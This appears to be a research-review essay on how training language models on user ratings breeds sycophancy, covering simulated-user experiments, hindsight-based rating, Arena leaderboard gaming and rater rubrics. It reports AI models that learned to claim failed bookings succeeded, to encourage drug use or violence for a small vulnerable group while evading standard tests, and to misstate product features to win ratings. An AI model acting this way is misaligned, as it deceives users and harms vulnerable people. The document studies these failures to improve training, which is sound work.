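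For the live chats, the researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and each model had only one side of the story. A model that talked a blameless participant into apologizing would serve her badly. So while the live chats are better evidence of what real requesters like, the imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misleads people, since outsiders had at least judged who was to blame.

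Users' preferences are less extreme than the paper's conclusions might suggest. After eight rounds with a model instructed to judge their conduct immoral, people rated its answers only about half a point lower than others rated the approving model's. Many users evidently tolerate criticism. Still, strong optimization can turn even a small difference in ratings into a large change in a model's behavior.

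Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgments with its own, or make personal decisions for her. In some, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

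That finding doesn't prove that people liked the harmful part. Such conversations are concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, and Meta's users also gave a disproportionate share of their hearts to emotional exchanges. A user may have given a thumbs-up because she was grateful for company, despite the bad advice. The ratings also don't show whether she would have preferred a more careful answer. Some users later regretted messages they had sent.

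### The few who reward harm

Average ratings can also be high while a model treats a small group of users badly. Williams and colleagues showed how training could produce this in experiments where language models played the users. They trained Llama 3 8B with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

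In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to do things like take drugs or commit violence. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

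Training on users' ratings can teach a model to give a small group encouragement instead of honest advice, even when most users reward honesty, because the model can tell the two kinds of user apart. Suppose that in every 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up only to honest advice and two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 98 thumbs-up, while one that gives each group what it rewards earns all 100. An A/B test would show a small improvement in ratings, and a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing none where the model gave encouragement instead of honest advice.

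In the fitness example, the majority's choice prevailed because the reward model had no information about who was asking. Here, the model has that information, and training gives users in the minority the responses they rate highly. This adaptation would protect a user who wants to be warned but harm one who wants to be encouraged.

The 2% is a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. The researchers also decided what the vulnerable users would reward, so the study shows what training does with such feedback rather than how common it is. They judged a trial with real users too expensive and ethically difficult. The result also appeared when the descriptions of users didn't label them as gullible. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training, so those tests didn't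 detect the problem.

Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The same lack of information makes hired raters poor substitutes for the user. The protection is weaker when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF, because the model can adapt to what they type.

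### What Arena votes rewarded

Companies compete for users' votes on the site Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. The site's operator, LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. The model's answers were longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reports that the ordinary version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once it was on the site. Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that the experimental one was optimized for chat. Despite its title, heise online's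 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site had no specific rule against customized models and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental".

The gap in rank shows that a company could make a model much more popular with voters, and that Meta didn't consider the popular version the right one to release. It doesn't measure how much emoticons helped, because the two versions may have differed in more than style.

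*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that companies could withhold disappointing scores. Reporting only the best score inflates rankings even without any tuning. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

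Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting to Arena. But training on real users' prompts could also make a model better at answering them, and a test made of similar prompts can't distinguish that from overfitting. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose that its experience there prompted the study.

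Knowing their own situation evidently doesn't stop users from preferring pleasant answers. Arena's voters write their own prompts, yet they tend to favor agreeable answers, and the Llama 4 case suggests that they also reward length and cheerfulness.

It is less clear whether users prefer validation more strongly than hired raters do. They plausibly would, because a hired rater has no pride at stake in a stranger's quarrel, but the *Science* experiments offer some evidence against this. People who only imagined a conflict, much as a hired rater would, favored the approving reply by 0.64 and 0.90 points, while people discussing their own conflict in live chats favored it by 0.46. The live chats differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. A direct test would have users and outsiders rate the same flattering and critical replies to the users' own problems.

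### Separating good feedback from bad

A developer could keep users' feedback but try to filter out feedback that rewards bad answers. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read the simulated conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

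Mixing in ordinary safety data helped even less in the therapy setting, including when it made up three-quarters of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was under control.

Meta's team had a similar problem with refusals. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, however justified, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Removing such examples with a safety classifier helped only marginally, and the team relied on its separate safety reward instead. To reduce the needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the version they tested, predicted hearts could offset lower helpfulness.

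Complaints need a different kind of sorting. If a user replies "No, that's wrong" to a correct statement and the developer counts this as a bad rating, training will push the model away from the truth and towards giving in. A judge could first label whether the complaint is fair. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that does something similar, though to measure sycophancy rather than to clean training data. For code, the developer can run the program to check whether the complaint is correct.

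For personal advice, such a judge brings back the problem that users' ratings were supposed to solve, because it is another outsider who doesn't know the situation. A workable rule might depend on what the complaint is about. If the tenant writes, "That's no use, I moved out in March", the developer should believe him, because only he knows that. But "You're wrong, he can't charge me for the walls" is a claim about the law, and someone should look it up before the model learns to agree with him.

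## What changes when answers are judged after their consequences?

The tenant rates his answer within a minute of reading it, but he doesn't find out whether the landlord can charge him for the walls until weeks later. Developers could collect the rating then.

A purchase shows what can change when a user waits to rate an answer. Suppose a buyer wants a television with a very sharp 8K picture. The shop's assistant can see the product details, but she can't. None of the sets on offer has 8K, but the assistant tells her that the cheapest one does. She buys it and gives the assistant five stars, and then the set arrives without 8K.

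Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and going home with nothing 0. The assistant's claim has made her 95% sure that the set has 8K, so when she pays she expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest assistant's answer would have led her to go home with nothing. If she rates the two answers by what she expects, the false one gets 0.90 and the honest one 0. If she rates them after the delivery, the false one gets −1 because the set lacks 8K, and the honest one still gets 0.

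Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a paper later published in the Findings of ACL 2026, call these the foresight value and the hindsight value of an interaction. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z)

The sums run over the possible states of the world s (here, the set has 8K or it doesn't). The buyer's state of mind after the conversation is z, and EU(s, z) is the benefit she can expect from whatever she does next. She assigns s the probability b(s | z), while P(s) is a probability that doesn't depend on what the assistant told her. The conversation affects both values through her decision to buy. But it also affects the foresight value through her belief about what she is buying, so a policy can raise that value just by sounding encouraging.

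Here the rater can't see what will happen after the answer, much as Lang and colleagues' rater couldn't see everything the assistant had done.

### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences because real deliveries take time, and exposing people to bad advice to collect training data would be hard to justify. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a customer talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates what the customer then discovers, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that.

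They tested it in three invented settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario offered three options, described by a price and eight features. The assistant, a Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could see all the details, but the customer had to ask about them. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training. With "partial hindsight", the customer learned only about the option she had chosen.

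True utility was −1 if the customer bought an option that didn't meet her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought a suitable option, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. The table gives results for Llama 2 in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard algorithm for training a policy against a reward model.

| Training method | When the evaluator rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
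|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, since every other outcome scores 0 or more. Nearly all of these customers were very satisfied with the service. With hindsight, average utility was 0.18, which is still not much better than the 0 a customer would get by always leaving without buying.

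Satisfaction was clearly lower with hindsight. Under PPO, it was about 3.8 on the original five-point scale, compared with about 4.9 without hindsight. A company that looked only at its ratings would conclude that the better assistant was worse.

The paper calls the version with immediate ratings RLHF, but a language model rather than humans gave the training labels. To check these labels, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's choice every time. This result is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

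The effects carried over, to some extent, to tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for invented information, Llama 3 scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. These changes are small, but notable given that the training was about selling televisions.

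### What buyers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues also ran the shop with 200 people recruited through the research site Prolific. Each person received a requirement, chose from set questions to ask an assistant about the options, and decided whether to buy. For half the participants, the assistant was a Llama 3 model trained on immediate ratings, and for the other half it was one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service, and buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the item or return it.

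| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference training. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with true utility.

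Participants didn't spend their own money or wait for a delivery, though, and the study took about five minutes. The researchers set the requirement, so the "outcome" was a line of text that answered one yes-or-no question. The study used only ten scenarios, which makes it a narrower test than its 200 participants might suggest. It shows that people revise their ratings when they learn that an assistant misinformed them, but not how they would judge advice with mixed results.

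### When is a simulation good enough?

Liang and colleagues argue that a language model's guess about the future can stand in for the future as long as it is independent of the answer being judged, even if it isn't very accurate. If the simulator never receives the conversation, the assistant's false claim about 8K can't change whether the simulated set has 8K. The simulator still makes mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by being more persuasive.

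They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small assistant model itself. Its simulations were less accurate, but the PPO-trained assistant still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

Independence removes one way to game the reward, but a policy can still learn which recommendations the simulator overrates. If the simulator underestimates how often cheap televisions break, training will favour cheap televisions, even if everything the assistant writes about them is true. The shop could hardly reveal this weakness, because its outcomes depended on a product table. A simulator for the woman with £20,000 would have to predict how a friend's bakery will do. For Aisha, the teenager recovering from anorexia, a simulator without her medical history would probably predict that she would lose some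 weight and be satisfied.

The paper's theorem concerns a different matter, which is how far ahead the evaluator has to see. It assumes that each step into the future counts for less than the one before, by a factor γ. If an evaluator has seen N steps of what followed two answers, the difference in value she sees is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. Her choices therefore come as close as one likes to those of someone who has seen everything. But with γ at 0.99, the same precision takes about 750 steps. The theorem gives little comfort about pension advice, where the important consequences come late and matter a great deal.

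Partial hindsight also leaves out what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. In one of the paper's own failure cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight tells her that only the $950 machine qualifies. She buys it, the racks adjust, and she has no reason to complain because she never learns about the cheaper one. A customer wrongly told that nothing suitable was in stock would also have no reason to complain. Full information about every option would fix this, but it is only easy to provide in an invented shop, and nobody has it in ordinary life.

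### What the immediate ratings taught

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how the assistants trained on immediate ratings misled their customers. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. He distinguished it from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

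Each of the 1,200 shop scenarios had three versions, in which the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often Llama 3 told the customer that the item had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
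| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

One possible explanation is that training had muddled the model's grasp of the facts. To test that, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the items and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its internal belief. Their index of indifference to truth is

BI = 1 − |r|

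where r is the correlation between that probability and what the model claims. If claims follow beliefs closely, the index is near 0. It is also near 0 for a consistent liar, whose claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. If claims have nothing to do with beliefs, it is 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model still represented the facts fairly well but had mostly stopped reporting them.

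The increase in paltering was more damaging than the change in outright false claims. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. It became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shop. Before training, an answer that contained paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility, other forms of bullshit being equal. After training, the drop was 0.89. A rater who sees what the customer ended up with has a chance of catching paltering, which a rater would miss by checking each sentence for errors.

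On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the four forms of bullshit the team measured each rose by only about 8 to 10 points. A language model did the labelling. It matched the majority of human labellers 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18).

These results come from the small RLHS models, which were trained on a language model's immediate preferences in a shop where an optimistic lie nearly always pleases the customer. They show how much dishonesty such training can produce when nothing in the reward checks the facts. Commercial assistants get many other kinds of training, so the rise from 11.8% to 67.9% is not an estimate of how often they lie.

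### Why a question loses to an answer

Sometimes the relevant consequence comes in the next message. Suppose someone asks who won the football championship, and 60% of the people who type this mean American football while 40% mean soccer. An assistant that assumes American football satisfies 60% of them, while one that asks which sport they mean can satisfy everyone one message later. But a rater who compares only these two replies sees a complete answer next to a reply that contains no information, and if she means American football, she'll choose the answer.

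Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so rarely ask. In their alternative, a simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the system gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer is what the user wanted. They repeat this for users who mean different things and prefer the response that satisfies the most users. If a question and a direct answer tie, they prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

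The test questions were search queries that people had typed into Google, with answers from several annotators. Of the 1,960 questions, 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below are out of 100 and combine how many of the system's answers were right with how many of the expected answers it found.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
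| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then trained on a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then trained on the answers that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons, hardly helped two of the three models. Labels that accounted for the next exchange did 4 to 6 points better.

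The advantage of asking over answering directly is probably smaller than the table implies. On questions with only one correct answer, always asking and training on the later answers raised scores by 12 to 15 points, as much as on ambiguous ones, even though clear questions shouldn't need clarifying. The simulated user had access to the intended answer, so its reply could contain a hint that no real user could give. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer itself, but not those with subtler clues.

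Deciding when to ask was harder than asking. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3 and asked a little over half the time. Its choices agreed with human judgments about which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. The reward for a message m is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

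reward(m) = average of [task success − cost of length + interactivity]

A language model simulates the user's next few turns several times. Task success is measured by comparing the final document, program or solution with a reference. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. An LLM judge scores how engaging the conversation was.

One example shows how the choice of reward changes which reply scores higher. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks about such details first. An LLM judge of helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. When the reward included two or three simulated turns, the reply that asked questions scored much higher because it led to a program that worked.

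In simulated tests, the trained model beat the same Llama model instructed to ask more questions. The paper reports that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this is a relative gain from low starting points. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. The 46% gain in interactivity is even less informative, because the model was trained partly on an LLM's ratings of interactivity.

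A study with 201 people is more convincing. Each person spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and took 10.4% less time. Fifty-seven percent of them gave their document a score in the top band, compared with 39% of those who used the original. One user of the original model complained that it had just agreed with her about nearly everything.

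The training also made the model ask too many clarifying questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Participants noticed the extra questions, and one disliked having to repeat information.

Both methods help an assistant find out what the user wants. Aisha would have benefited if the assistant had asked about her health before writing a diet plan. But the reward doesn't take into account what happens after the conversation. Wu and colleagues' participants rated their personal statements on the day they wrote them, not after an admissions office had read them. The tenant could have a long, pleasant exchange about his deposit, answer all the assistant's questions, and still misunderstand the law.

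### After real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude provides some evidence about later consequences. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, or leads her to make value judgments that aren't her own or to act in ways that don't fit her values. They chose these three criteria partly because each can lead people to do things they later regret. They could usually measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a chat transcript ends before the user acts.

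A few users came back after acting on their conversations with Claude. Some regretted sending messages it had drafted for them. "It wasn't me", one wrote, and another thought they should have listened to their intuition. A thumbs-up given before they sent the draft would have recorded the opposite judgment. Other users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed, and had acted on them. Someone who still believes the theory has no reason to rate the conversation poorly, however long the developer waits to ask.

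The researchers acknowledge two possible explanations for the high thumbs-up rates for conversations with disempowering potential. Users may be giving approval that they would later withdraw, or some may want to hand over their decisions and would still say so a year later. The thumbs-up rates would mislead a developer only in the first case. A delayed rating could help distinguish the two cases, which the thumbs-up rates alone can't do.

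Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. On invented prompts, it still sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. In conversations where users had left feedback, moderate or severe signs of disempowerment also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect a change in the models, in the people who leave feedback, or in how much they trust the assistant.

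### When the answer changes how the user sees the outcome

Whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on what the assistant told the buyer, but how a user judges a quarrel with her sister might. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user that her sister is selfish. The sister then doesn't call for a month, and the user takes this as proof and later rates the advice highly. The formula for hindsight value assumes fixed preferences and an ability to recognise the outcome for what it is, but the conversation may have changed both.

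There is no direct test of this, but Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, show that people have trouble noticing the relevant behaviour. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two other language models scored the replies on how much they soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the writer's view of events and of who was to blame.

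Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend's replies endorsed the writer's view more than the default replies did (by 0.21 standard deviations) and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist's replies did the reverse.

Ninety-four ordinary adults then judged 90 of these replies. Two clinically trained annotators had both marked 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of raters identified only 18 of them, even though the researchers asked directly about each behaviour. The raters found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default.

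The equal ratings are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so the raters may have seen the difference and thought it unimportant. With 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The clinically trained annotators didn't agree very well about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since some of the writers had presumably been treated badly. Chi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards, and their raters judged replies to strangers.

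Still, the result is a reason for caution about delayed ratings of emotional support. If people miss endorsement even when asked to look for it, a user who felt comforted by it may not realize months later that it was why she and her sister stopped speaking. Someone else would have to examine the replies, as the clinically trained annotators did.

### Luck and delay

Luck makes individual outcomes a poor guide to the quality of advice, as the bakery investment showed, but it harms training less than persuasion does. Suppose good advice about deposits gets the money back 60% of the time and poor advice 50%. If one tenant follows each, the good advice does better in 30% of such pairs, the poor advice does better in 20%, and the rest are ties. The good advice therefore wins 60% of the pairs that aren't ties, and a reward model fitted to enough of these comparisons would score it higher. But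 if a confident tone wins 64% of immediate comparisons for a wrong answer, more data only makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher.

To detect a difference between 60% and 50% by the usual statistical standards, however, a researcher would need to follow roughly 385 tenants for each kind of advice. The tenants who report back may also be atypical, since someone who lost his deposit may have stopped using the assistant.

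Waiting for consequences also delays the labels used to train reward models. These models stay accurate partly because developers keep collecting labels on the policy's latest answers. A deposit dispute can last for months, and by the time it is resolved, the policy may write quite different answers. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it would face this delay if its ratings waited for real consequences. The main practical advantage of simulated outcomes is that they are available immediately, but for a deposit dispute the simulator has to get the tenancy law right.

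## Can instructions to raters define the user's real interest?

Companies can improve their labels before a deposit dispute ends by telling raters in advance what to reward. A rater told to mark down legal advice that ignores the lease could have picked answer B for the tenant within a minute, without knowing any tenancy law. The same instructions can serve as a rubric for an LLM judge, so one page can shape a very large number of ratings.

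### What companies have asked raters to do

Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from the instructions they gave labelers for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. A good answer had to be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer had to follow the user's intention, which included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if they had worded it badly. It also had to avoid rambling or assuming facts that the user hadn't supplied. A truthful answer had to correct false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the answer had to correct the mistake rather than say the matter was unclear. The instructions also counted bad real-world advice as harm.

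These aims can conflict, so the instructions included a rule for trade-offs. For most tasks, labelers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could favor the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. The question here is a legal one, so a labeler who noticed that answer A overstated the tenant's case should have picked B.

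However, labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data. The alternative was to teach the model to refuse some requests, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later work, partly because the right refusals depend on the product and partly because a model might start refusing innocent requests. In the evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first "since this is what we really care about". Training therefore pushed InstructGPT towards an order of priorities that its developers reversed when they evaluated it.

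The team had also tried asking labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. Asking them to reward whatever serves the user in the long run would require at least as much speculation.

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote the team's hope that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would pay off about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. Which question the raters answered still mattered a great deal. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. (The prompts differed too, since workers on the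 harmlessness task were trying to provoke bad behavior.)

Other developers have asked raters narrower questions. For Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, DeepMind asked raters whether a reply had broken one specific rule, such as a rule against pretending to be human. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2 gave each answer separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Such questions are easier to answer, but a reply can do well on all of them and still leave the user worse off.

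### Three verdicts on a weak business plan

Two newer documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, come closer to describing a user's informed interest. Both set out how a model should behave, but a company could also give either to a rater or an LLM judge as a standard. In the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users rather than flatter them, and to act as a firm sounding board when someone wants feedback on their work. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. This condition is close to the philosophers' tests of what a person would want if informed.

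Suppose a man writes, "I'm about to quit my job and open a board-game café in my village. Here's my plan. Please tell me what's great about it!" The plan needs 60 paying customers a day, and the village has 900 people. Answer A praises the menu, the logo and his courage. Answer B praises the menu, then warns that the village may be too small to supply that many customers and suggests running a weekly games night at the pub before he resigns.

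Under the InstructGPT evaluation instructions, a labeler who read the plan closely should probably choose B. Answer A does what the user asked, and each compliment may be true, but OpenAI's definition of truthfulness also ruled out misleading him. A would have had a better chance under the training instructions, which put helpfulness first.

The HH-RLHF instruction to pick the more helpful and honest reply doesn't define the user's real interest. One rater might think encouragement helps the user more, while another might think a warning does, and both would be following the instruction.

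Anthropic's constitution favors B more clearly, because he would presumably want to know about the customers before he resigned. But a rater who applies it has to guess what a stranger would think on reflection. If the user has already signed the lease and needs a cheerful speech for tomorrow's opening, A may be the more useful reply. The rater can't determine from any of these documents which situation applies.

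### Do specific questions make raters agree?

Instructions work only if raters apply them in much the same way. All 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, yet labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving annotators more structure helps. Fifteen experienced annotators, split into three groups, chose between answers to 20 queries. The first group had no guidance. The second checked each answer against a five-point specification of quality before choosing. The third first answered four to eight yes-or-no questions, called unit tests, written for that particular query. In the table, Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group's agreement exceeded chance.

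| Guidance | Fleiss' kappa | Queries with a unanimous choice | Queries with high disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Five-point specification | 0.32 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Yes-or-no questions for each query | 0.52 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The paper also reports overall agreement of 71% without guidance, 80% with the specification and 86% with the questions. The first figure makes the annotators without guidance look more consistent than they were. The figures are consistent with groups of five, where "agreement" means the average share of annotators who sided with the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 69% on that measure. If that is how agreement was measured, two members of a group picked the same answer about 54% of the time without guidance, 67% with the specification and 77% with the questions.

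The improvement is large, but the unguided group did unusually badly. InstructGPT's labelers, who had written instructions but no specific questions, agreed 73% of the time, so the questions might add less to a well-run labeling project. Each group was also so small that one careless annotator could noticeably lower its score, and the team was testing its own method.

Part of the gain probably comes from working through a shared checklist, as with Malaviya and colleagues' raters. In 89% of cases, annotators in the third group chose the answer that had passed the most questions.

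Raters who follow the same checklist can agree and still be wrong about the user's interest. Suppose the questions for the tenant's prompt are "Does the reply give a clear answer?", "Does it include a letter he can send?" and "Is it easy to follow?" Answer A passes all three, and answer B fails at least the first two. Every rater would pick A, and the tenant would send the stern letter. If raters instead had to judge whether the reply told him to check the lease and the state of the walls, they would all pick B. Since raters would agree fully in both cases, their agreement can't show which checklist serves him better.

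In the experiment, four experienced annotators wrote the questions used to check whether answers were accurate and grounded in the retrieved documents. Those criteria make sense for a system that answers from documents, but the paper doesn't test whether the questions matched what users would have wanted on reflection.

Questions written by a language model may not work as well as those written by people. In a separate test, the team's scoring model had to identify the preferred answer in each pair from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. It was right 91.6% of the time when it considered only whether an answer was helpful, but 81.8% of the time when it used eight questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each query. It did best, at 93.4%, with eight general questions whose weights the team had learned from preference data. Lv and colleagues say that rubrics written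 by language models typically lack any grounding in human preferences or expertise, so they trained their rubric writer on experts' choices. Those choices and RewardBench both measure only what people approve of.

### When a kind word rewards agreement

Badly chosen wording can do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with about 3,600 values that an earlier project had found in real conversations between people and AI, and picked 20 because they seemed likely to make an LLM judge favor sycophantic replies. All 20 sounded harmless, and they included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

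Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The researchers' prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric credited replies that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favored avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Under the supportiveness rubric, the reply that praised the café owner's courage would win easily.

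For comparison, each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that put its opposite first. The team trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics, with an LLM judge giving the rewards, and measured how often each copy failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate averaged 39.88% when the value was emphasized and 36.93% when it was suppressed, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

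A model trained with a neutral judge had a rate of 37.89%, so emphasizing the values added only about 2 points. The rest of the gap came from the suppressed rubrics lowering the rate, which is a small effect for a set of rubrics that included an open instruction to avoid corrections. But the gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further.

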